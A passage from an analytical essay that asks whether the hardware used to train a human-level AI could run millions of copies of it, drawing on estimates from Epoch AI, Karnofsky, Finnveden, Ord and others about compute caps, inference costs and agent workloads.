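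Barnett and Gundlach do not really contradict each other, because finding an idea can take far less computing power than exploiting it. Eight chips were enough to discover the transformer, but most of its benefit appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Even a huge increase in research effort might not remove the need for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an economic formula in which researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of computation. With one setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers could speed up software progress by no more than about 30 times.

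In machine learning, the hardware probably doesn't sit idle until the software is written. Drexler's claim about capacity can still be right, because the machines that train a model can run it afterwards. In his translation example, training keeps the reference machine busy throughout, but running the finished system takes only a tiny fraction of its capacity.

Go provides another example. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that the program KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core, even when it barely searches ahead, while older programs could not reach that level on large clusters. KataGo hardly needs modern hardware to run, but nobody could have trained its neural network on the ordinary computers of 20 years earlier.

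This changes the third step of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, where they assume that the first AI uses all the hardware its makers can afford. If training is the difficult part, the makers still have the training hardware when they finish. The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that the hardware used to train a human-level system similar to a language model could run millions of copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a similar estimate by Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. Another post, *before smart ai there will be many mediocre or specialized*, points out that the more computing power training takes, the more copies the same computing power can run. A shortage of training hardware could therefore delay the first system and still leave its makers with a large surplus for running it, so an early transition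 would not have to be gradual.

The surplus is smaller if each copy needs a lot of computation to do its work. The owner may also prefer to use the chips to train the next model. That would reduce the number of copies at work, but the owner could reverse the choice at any time.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation needs a detailed scan of a brain, knowledge of how its parts behave, and a computer large enough to run the copy. If the scan and the knowledge come first, hardware will determine when the first emulation can run.

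The wait depends on how much detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating individual neurons and their spikes would take 10^18 FLOP/s, which would require 1,000 H100 chips costing $40 million. They estimated that emulating the electrical behaviour inside each cell would take 10^22 FLOP/s, which would require ten million chips costing $400 billion. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of the more detailed emulation would take 35 years to fall to $40 million.

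An emulation also needs no large training run, because its abilities come from the person whose brain was scanned. Its makers would therefore not own a fleet of training machines that they could switch to running copies. This is the clearest case in which broad competence could arrive without superhuman computing capacity. Sandberg saw this as a possible advantage, and suggested in his summary that faster work on scanning and neuroscience might cause an early transition in which hardware limited the number of copies.

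He also pointed out that this fails if neuroscience is the slow part. Computers would keep improving while scientists worked out how neurons behave, and the first emulation would arrive with a surplus of hardware, just as AI would. Researchers have failed to simulate the roundworm, and computing power was not the main obstacle, which suggests that the hardware is more likely to come first. Researchers might also learn enough about the brain from an emulation to write a more efficient program, which would need less hardware than the emulation.

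### Shortages

Shortages of chips, memory or electricity could slow the growth of computing power. But slower growth alone would not hold total capacity near human scale, because the existing machines would keep running. Even if chip production stopped completely, the capacity of the 1.7 million machines in the earlier comparison would fall only as chips wore out.

Electricity leads to a similar result. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. If one chip does one person's work, a data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips can do the work of about 140,000 people. Limited power could keep such a site near human scale only if matching one person took thousands of chips.

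Memory would be a tighter limit if every copy had to learn separately, because each copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need its own terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 1.7 million of them could hold only about 130,000 separate copies, though that is still as many as the people in a medium-sized city.

Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on energy, chip supply or permitted computing would also substantially slow progress in algorithms, if most of that progress depends on scale. Premise 4 is about whether the hardware or the software comes first, and a shortage that delays both does not necessarily change the order. Broadly capable AI could, for example, arrive ten years later with much the same surplus of computing power.

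### Export controls and caps

Export controls affect who has the hardware. A country that could obtain only 10,000 H100s would have enough computing power for 10,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each, while its rivals might have a hundred times as much. Barnett thinks that US-led controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they probably already have enough chips for the research. Such a country might develop or copy the software but have too few chips to run it widely. Once the software spread, any country with more chips could run it on a larger scale.

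Direct caps on computing could go further. Barnett considers limiting either the number of operations an organisation can perform in a given period or the hardware it can own. The first two rows of the table are his examples of how such caps might work. The third is a strict cap he tests against past innovations, and the fourth is roughly the hardware he projects a typical innovation will need by 2028. The last column counts streams of Mistral Large 4 at ten tokens a second, ignoring memory limits.

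| Cap on one organisation | Average FLOP/s | Workers at 10^15 FLOP/s each | Streams at 10^12 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP a month | 4 × 10^14 | 0.4 | 400 |
| 5 H100s | 5 × 10^15 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 8 H100s | 8 × 10^15 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 H100s | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The first three caps could keep a single organisation near human scale, at least if a worker needs as much computation as Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. They would not keep the world's total capacity near human scale, because 100,000 organisations with eight chips each would have 800,000 workers. To do that, governments would have to take most existing chips out of use. A cap on training alone would not limit the number of copies.

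A fixed cap would also become less strict over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, developers could train an equally capable model with about 1/240 of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress would be slower for anyone held to a small computing budget, so the cap might stay effective for longer than that rate implies.

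Even a tight cap might not prevent the software from being developed. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list used no more than the equivalent of eight H100s, and he thinks researchers under a cap would find ways to use less. If governments limited the use of chips but factories kept making them, unused hardware would accumulate, which does not normally happen in machine learning. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a similar policy, a restriction on computing for training. Such a restriction would lead to rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if they could then largely catch up to where they would have been. Catching up could be quick for running copies, since the owners would already have the chips.

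## How many copies the available hardware can run

Drexler points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over any number of copies. The chips used to train a language model can also run copies of it, and the amount of computation used in training determines roughly how much text those chips could then generate.

A copy here means one stream of work, such as one conversation or one agent doing one job. Copies on the same machine share one stored set of parameters, so a thousand copies do not need a thousand machines.

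### From training to running

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model (6 FLOP per active parameter rather than 2), because the computer also has to work backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. For a model with P active parameters and D training tokens:

- Computation for training = 6 × P × D
- Computation to generate one token = 2 × P
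- Tokens the training computation could generate instead = 6PD / 2P = 3D

The size of the model cancels out when the computation used for training is divided by the computation needed to run one copy. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computation to run, but it also took ten times as much to train on the same text, so its developer needed ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

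As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the amount that *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives for Meta's Llama 3.

1. The same computation could generate 3 × 15 trillion = 45 trillion tokens.
2. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 2,000 hours a year gets through 100 × 60 × 2,000 = 12 million tokens a year.
3. 45 trillion tokens therefore equal 3.75 million years of human work.
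4. If training took three months, the chips could produce this much four times a year, which matches a workforce of 15 million people.

Only about 3.4 million copies would be running at any given moment. They would work day and night, while a person who works 2,000 hours a year is on the job less than a quarter of the time.

Real chips would produce less than this, because waiting for data from memory slows them more when generating text than when training models. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 30% of their full speed when they run models. If the chips in the example reached 40% when training and 10% when generating text, the workforce would shrink from 15 million to 3.75 million.

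Finnveden (2023), in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, explains why developers who use more computation to train a model can also run more copies of it. He assumes that developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule from research on a model called Chinchilla. A model with ten times the parameters then needs ten times the text, so training it takes 100 times the computation, while running it takes only ten times as much. If training lasts as long as before, the developer needs 100 times the hardware, which can run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the original hardware could run of the smaller one.

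The count also depends on how efficiently the model learns. If a better method needed only 15 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the computation used for training would be enough for 3,750 years of work rather than 3.75 million. But training a model of the same size would also cost a thousandth as much, so the developer could probably get many more chips than it had needed for training.

Nobody knows whether such a large saving is possible. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that a person's senses take in about 6 × 10^15 bits in 20 years, roughly 25 times as much data as Llama 3's training text. The comparison is rough because most of what people take in is sight and sound, and much of it repeats.

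### Counts for systems that do not yet exist

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines a system that arrives around 2036 and can do roughly what a person who works remotely can do. He draws on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training the system takes 10^30 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The training computation could then run a single copy for:

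10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The available hardware could run about 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky describes this as 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the count. But he also assumes that training takes fairly little computing power, to fit an early arrival date, which lowers it. He says that Cotra's central estimates for both would give more copies.

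Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware, and they could work on ways to run more copies on each chip. He thinks these efforts could bring the total to billions. But adding hardware depends on having chips to rent, and rival developers would be bidding for the same ones.

Finnveden instead estimated the smallest number of tokens that the world could produce with a human-level model soon after someone had trained it. The worst case is the largest model anyone can afford to train, because a smaller one would be cheaper to run. He calculates it as follows:

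1. In 2023, the world's graphics processors and other AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He assumes that a quarter of this, 10^21 FLOP/s, would go to the model.
2. A year of training at that rate takes about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.
3. With 20 training tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 11 trillion parameters.
4. He allows 4 FLOP per parameter for each generated token, twice the usual figure, because he expects chips to run at half their full speed. The hardware then produces about 23 million tokens a second.

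At 23 million tokens a second, the hardware could run about 500,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. It could run about 14 million if each copy only had to match a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute.

This lower bound is somewhat uncertain. Finnveden says that a quarter of the world's chips is probably too high, because many of them lack the memory to run such a large model. He also assumes that learning does not become much more efficient. If a model needed 100 times less text for each parameter, the same year of training would produce a model ten times larger, and the bound would fall to 2.3 million tokens a second. The estimate also counts tokens rather than finished work, and a system that has to reason at length would get less done with the same number of tokens.

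Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects AI to provide the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he assumes that the world will have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. He bases the thinking speed on the pace of a person's internal monologue and calls it a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

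### OpenAI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI made a similar calculation for hardware and software that already existed. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its model GPT-5 could do. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day. One estimate started from the hardware. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day after allowing for time the chips spent waiting. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. This gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

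The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT probably handled around 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens for each. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google reportedly processed about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025.

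Epoch AI then converted tokens into an equivalent number of workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, which makes OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. The second uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million combines both methods.

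Epoch AI also mentions "tens of millions of workers", meaning people whose jobs might change if AI could do a good share of the work in the economy. Their jobs might change because AI would often be much cheaper. For example, an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 in a software engineer's pay and $1 to $10 in GPT-5's tokens. Seven million cheap AI workers could therefore affect the pay and jobs of many more people than they could replace.

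### The size of the fleet

OpenAI's hardware has grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.743 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The earlier comparison of a fleet with different estimates of the brain used this figure, rounded to 1.7 million. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on OpenAI's reports of its electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

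OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run models for customers, and the rest for research and training. Half of its fleet at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100s. If each chip still supported as many digital workers as in the October estimate, the total would rise from 7 million to about 13 million, not counting any chips that OpenAI could switch from research.

The other leading developers have fleets of a similar size. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.58 million H100s for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. With OpenAI's fleet, the total is about 6.1 million. Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. At that rate, the five fleets could match about 6 million people if they ran at full speed.

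Karnofsky's example needs much more hardware than any of these companies has. Running 300 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each would take about 30 million H100s running at full speed, or 17 times OpenAI's fleet. But OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

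At the growth rate of 2024 and 2025, the number of copies a fleet could run would double about every six months, even if each copy still needed just as much computation. If human-level work took ten times more computation than expected, OpenAI would reach the same number of workers about 20 months later. Even large errors in the estimates therefore matter less, but only while the growth continues.

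OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they have to keep paying to use the chips after training ends. To run the copies for as long as the training lasted, a developer has to pay for the same amount of computation again. A company that had spent all its money on training could not do this at first, although investors would probably be more willing to pay for copies of a working system than for an attempt to build one.

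### Why the counts differ

The published counts assume different amounts of hardware, but the larger problem is that they use different standards for how much computation equals one human worker. The table applies several standards to the same hardware, the part of OpenAI's fleet that Epoch AI estimated could perform 10^25 FLOP and produce 19 trillion tokens a day.

| What equals one human worker | Needed per day | Workers |
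|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 100 tokens a minute for 8 hours | 48,000 tokens | 400 million |
| Thinking at 100 tokens a minute for 24 hours | 144,000 tokens | 130 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's use on software tasks, low end | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Writing 50 tokens a second for 24 hours | 4.3 million tokens | 4.4 million |
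| GPT-5's use on software tasks, high end | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | 120,000 |

The highest count is more than 3,000 times the lowest, although nothing about the chips or the model has changed.

By Aschenbrenner's standard (the second row), OpenAI was already running the equivalent of 130 million people in 2025, more than the 100 million researchers he expected from a future system. Its models could not do the research of 130 million people. Matching the pace of someone's internal monologue is therefore not enough to match their work, and counts based only on that pace are probably much too high for models like GPT-5.

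The brain standard gives the lowest count because it assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain. To produce text at the speed of thought, 380 words a minute or about eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would use between 10^12 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the 10^15 assumed for a brain. Epoch AI says that the brain standard gives a result about 500 times smaller than its own method does, but its published figures of 7 million and roughly 100,000 differ by a factor of about 70. The brain standard also assumes that a brain works all day. If a person works only eight hours a day, the count rises from 120,000 to about 350,000.

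For software, the rows based on METR's tests are the most useful, because they use the number of tokens a model spent on real tasks. They still cover a tenfold range, and the ratio differs for other kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The same fleet could therefore do the work of hundreds of millions of translators or only a few million programmers.

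The brain standard would matter again if the tasks that models cannot yet do turned out to need as much computation as a brain performs. It would give a fair count of workers who could do all tasks, whereas the token standards would count workers who could do only some of them.

### Digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems that people might consider worthy of moral concern. It defines a digital mind as a system with several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and flexible intelligence. Such a system need not be conscious or able to do a person's job.

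Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in 2030 in two ways. The first adds up the likely demand for products such as virtual friends, personal assistants, tutors and game characters, and gives a median of 4.8 million. The second starts from the world's computing power. If 0.01% of it goes to digital minds, and each needs about as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, there could be 44 million. With faster growth in chips and a share of 0.1%, there could be about 500 million.

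The second method multiplies three numbers that nobody knows well, and the computation needed for each mind is especially uncertain. In an example for 2050, Shiller supposes that the world's chips can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s and that 0.1% of this goes to digital minds. If each mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the chips can run only 20,000 minds. His estimates for the same year based on the small language model are in the billions.

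These numbers also can't be compared directly with counts of workers. Shiller counts one mind for each relationship, so a model that talks to 100 people as their virtual friend counts as 100 minds. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week. One continuous stream of computation could therefore run 28 virtual friends in turn, but could do the full-time work of only about four people.

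Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. A person wants only so many friends or secretaries, however cheap they become. He thinks research is different, because fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could perhaps use an almost unlimited number of workers. Hardware limits may therefore matter most for AI that does research.

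### Agents at work in 2026

Actual use gives some idea of how far developers are from the limits of their hardware. In September 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second nonstop, they would produce about 130 billion tokens a day. That is less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI a year earlier. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was larger than OpenAI's was at the time of that estimate.

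Hardware alone probably does not explain why Anthropic had 30,000 agents rather than several million. Anthropic also needs its chips to serve customers and train models, and agents use computation to read as well as to write. But someone has to find useful work for each agent and decide whether to trust the result, and the output of 30,000 agents may already be a lot for a company's staff to check. The agents were also not equivalent to 30,000 employees, because an agent may work on one small part of a job for a few minutes and then stop.

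A software project from July 2026 shows what far fewer copies can do on a suitable task. Agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, covering 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. They used about 50 workflows, each an organised series of steps. They averaged almost 49,000 lines a day, or about 1,000 per workflow if all the workflows ran the whole time.

Porting a program suits this way of working unusually well. The original shows what the new version should do, different agents can take different files, and programmers can run both versions to check whether they behave the same way. Designing a new product has none of these advantages at the start, so the same 50 workflows might achieve much less.

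### What a human-equivalent worker leaves out

Epoch AI says its figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks GPT-5 can do. People can do many things that the model cannot do with any amount of computation, so extra copies do not help with them. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work in a project, and people have to do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. Even an unlimited number of copies could make the project only ten times faster. If AI could do 99% of the work, that limit would rise to 100 times, a larger gain than multiplying the copies by a million would bring.

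Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that his copies can do nearly everything a remote worker can. His 300 million copies are therefore more significant than the 400 million workers in the first row of the table.

Finnveden concludes that if models can produce tens of millions of tokens a second, they can do more research than people long before each token is worth a second of a researcher's thought. He therefore expects early AI research to depend on large amounts of mediocre thinking. The systems might work through many more steps than a skilled person needs, divide a problem into small parts, or generate a huge number of solutions and choose the best. Together, they might look from the outside like one very clever system.

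On this view, it would be a mistake to count a million copies as a million researchers and then add their combined intelligence on top, because the copies may need to work together just to match a much smaller number of good researchers. A commenter on the post objected that longer reasoning can also make a model's answers qualitatively better, which more copies working in parallel might not do. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps still fits his description.

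Copies do have advantages that human teams lack. Finnveden suggests that a system could split into ten copies, investigate ten ideas, and then have each copy read what all the others found, because a model reads much faster than it writes. Ten people would need a long meeting to do the same. Copies can also work quickly. The same commenter notes that leading models commonly wrote 100 tokens a second by then, and that special hardware could run a large model at about 1,000.

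The usual way to make up for unreliable workers is to have them check one another, but this works less well with copies of a model than with people. All the copies have the same parameters, so whatever causes one to misunderstand a problem is likely to affect the rest. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fault in a program. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same faults.

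Real copies would fall between these extremes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two copies can reach different answers, and a developer can give them different instructions or information. Tests that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works, catch mistakes that every copy would make. Where no such test exists, a developer may get more from a second model with different training than from another million copies of the first.

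## Capable systems that are expensive to run

A developer can use spare chips to run more copies of a model or to spend more computation on each task to improve the result, which researchers call inference scaling. If the first broadly capable system needs a great deal of computation per task to reach human level, chips that could otherwise have run millions of copies could run only a few, or run them slowly. This is currently the strongest argument against Drexler's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power or on a shortage of chips.

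### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model write for longer before it answers. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. They give a model problems with known answers and reward the chains of steps that end in the right answer, and the model learns to make good use of longer chains. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known system of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in computation per problem raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80%. Each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points.

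An operator can also have the model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one correct solution. Somebody still has to identify a correct one. For a program this may only mean running some tests, but checking a legal opinion could take an expert nearly as long as writing it. When the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the model made six attempts at each puzzle in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute setting, which used 172 times as much computation.

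Teams of agents combine the two methods. One agent divides up the job, several work on the parts, and others check the results. Each agent has to read the background, so a team may use many more tokens than a single agent, although it may finish sooner. Running attempts or agents in parallel takes more hardware but little extra time, while a long chain of reasoning delays the answer.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects extra computation to help most on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively and on tasks that take people a long time. An operator can therefore use 1,000 times the usual computation on a hard mathematical problem and no extra on an easy question. The gains tend to level off after computation has increased by a few orders of magnitude.

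### Fewer copies of a better system

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that if each job takes 100 times as much computation, a developer that has just finished a new model can do only 1% as many jobs on the chips that trained it. The developer could instead run the usual number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Dario Amodei had expected AI systems to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and a hundredfold slowdown would leave them between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

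Using the system also costs more, up to ten times as much for each tenfold increase in computation. Ord thinks the first human-level systems might therefore cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, their owner could not immediately use profits from cheap AI labour to rent chips for more copies. Safety researchers and governments would have a chance to study the systems before the technology had much effect on society.

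An earlier version of his essay, published by Forethought, gives a rule for how much the extra computation is worth:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The 0.7 is a compromise between studies that found that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pre-training. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation, the extra inference is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training. The model should then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

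The same rule shows that the 1% figure is only approximate. A hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to a 25-fold increase (1.4 orders of magnitude) in pre-training. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 25 times the training computation needs five times the computation for each token. On the same chips, the model that reasons for longer could therefore do 5% as many jobs as the larger model. But training the larger model in the same time would take 25 times the chips. A developer with those chips could do 500 times as many jobs with the larger model as a developer who relied on longer reasoning with the original chips. Inference scaling reduces the number of copies partly because it lets a developer reach a given ability with far fewer chips.

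Ryan Kidd drew a similar conclusion from o3 in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025). At its best setting, o3 was estimated to cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. Kidd thought that leading models would cost around 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, making Karnofsky's scenario of several hundred million copies much less plausible. ARC Prize later raised its figure for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle, and Ord (2025) inferred that the best setting had cost about $30,000.

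That level of performance now costs very little. o3 scored 88% on the puzzles, and ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle, almost 6,000 times less than Kidd's figure. This drop in price is unusually large, probably in part because many developers were working on this test. But it happened in less than two years, which shows that it is risky to infer a lasting limit from the cost of a first demonstration.

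### Training on expensive answers

Gwern, commenting on Kidd's post, argued that a model like o1 is useful mainly as a source of training data. When it finds a correct answer after a long search, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what is left. The next model then needs less search to solve the same problem.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, worked this way. Forethought describes the process:

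1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which move a skilled player would choose and who will win.
2. Two copies of it play 25,000 games. Before each move, a search program consults the network thousands of times to look ahead, which makes its play much stronger and much more expensive.
3. The developers train the network to predict the moves that the search chose.
4. The new network plays better than the old one without any search, and better still with it, so the developers repeat the process.

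The final network needed little computing power to run. Gwern notes that it played at about the level of a human professional without looking ahead. If language models follow the same pattern, developers will use compute-heavy reasoning mostly during training, and the systems they release could be capable and run in large numbers.

Every game of Go ends with a winner, and other commenters asked what would replace that clear result in other tasks. A computer can check a program or a formal proof, but it is much harder to tell whether a longer search produced a better summary of a book. Reasoning may therefore stay expensive longest in work that nobody can grade reliably.

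### What a day of work takes

The earlier example of a 15-million-person workforce assumed that a day's work takes 48,000 tokens, but agents use far more. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for tasks such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Very roughly, their examples suggest that eight hours of an analyst's work costs $7 to $30 in tokens. The firm estimates that it pays an average of about $1 per million tokens, so that work takes 7 to 30 million tokens.

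With 10 million tokens per workday, the calculation becomes:

1. One worker needs 10 million × 250 days = 2.5 billion tokens a year.
2. The chips in the example can produce 45 trillion tokens every three months, or 180 trillion a year.
3. 180 trillion / 2.5 billion = 72,000 workers.

This is about 200 times fewer than 15 million, but it treats all tokens alike, and the agent has already read most of them. SemiAnalysis reports that its coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and that at least 90% of what they read comes from stored text. Applying those proportions to 10 million tokens gives this breakdown:

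| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text, read again | 9 million | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| New text | 1 million | $5 | $5 |
| Text the agent writes | 33,000 | $25 | $0.80 |

The total is about $10, which agrees with the average price of $1 per million tokens. The agent writes only 33,000 tokens, fewer than the 48,000 that a person supposedly thinks in a day, and nearly all the rest are tokens it reads.

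If stored text required no computation, a workday would take as much computation as processing about one million tokens, and the same chips could do the work of about 700,000 people. The true number is between 72,000 and 700,000, because the chips still have to hold the stored text in memory and compare new tokens with it. Applying the earlier allowance for time lost while generating text would cut both ends of that range to about a quarter.

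A single machine may still do better than a brain at this rate. Suppose Mistral Large 4 could do the analyst's work with the same 10 million tokens, and the work takes a tenth of a brain, as assumed earlier. R would then fall from 100 to about 3 if every token counts in full, or to about 28 if stored text doesn't count. Opus 4.7 may be a much larger model, which would make its R lower.

### Compared with a person's pay

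A person paid $50 to $100 an hour costs $400 to $800 a day, so $7 to $30 in tokens is 1 to 8% of that cost. Redwood Research gets a similar result for the tasks in METR's tests. On tasks of a length that a leading model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% as much as a person, and this percentage has not risen as models have improved. On this view, the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

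Ord's figures for the same kind of test are less favourable. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 on tasks that take two hours. On tasks that take an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 per hour of human work, more than a person would charge. The two calculations may differ because a model is cheap for work well within its ability and becomes much more expensive near its limit. The first system to manage a new kind of work is by definition near its limit, so Ord's figures are probably the better guide to what that work will cost at first.

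The 3% figure also understates the cost of finished work, because only half of attempts succeed. If a person needs a tenth of the usual working time to check each attempt, two attempts, one of which succeeds, cost 2 × (3% + 10%) = 26% as much as human labour. Most of this is the checker's time, which cheaper tokens would not reduce.

Prices may not cover the full cost of providing the service, either. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) cites a PitchBook analysis that found AI developers' margins were still negative. OpenAI was on course to burn $14 billion that year. But a company can charge more for tokens than they cost to produce and still lose money because of research and training. Anthropic's margin reportedly rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025. Even if customers paid half of what their tokens cost, the full cost would be only 6% of a person's pay, rather than 3%.

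### Agents at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every workday of human labour, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

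These figures give a rough minimum for the price of an agent's time. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, the average was at least 0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600 = $940 a day. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $300 for eight hours of running time, or $38 an hour. The eight-hour price is at least ten times the SemiAnalysis figure, but SemiAnalysis priced work that takes a person eight hours, while the OpenAI figure is for eight hours of an agent's time, however much it gets done. An agent might finish that work in one hour, or spend all eight on something that turns out to be useless.

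OpenAI says that its computing power has "grown significantly" since 2025, without giving a number. At its growth rate in 2024 and 2025, its computing power would have grown by about a third between the start of June and mid-August, while the agents' running time more than tripled. Using OpenAI's figures, the investor Tomasz Tunguz put the median researcher's spending in late March at $14 (Tunguz, 2026), less than a fortieth of the August figure if the $14 was also a daily amount. New chips cannot explain such a large rise. OpenAI must have had enough computing power in March to run many more agents than its researchers were using, and their use was probably limited by how useful the agents were.

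The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The 3.1 agent-workdays are therefore not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers.

### How long a hundredfold disadvantage would last

Epoch AI accepts that hard tasks can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

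Prices fall partly because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and train models to reason more concisely. Engineers also find ways to produce each token with less computation, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, and the price falls tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later.

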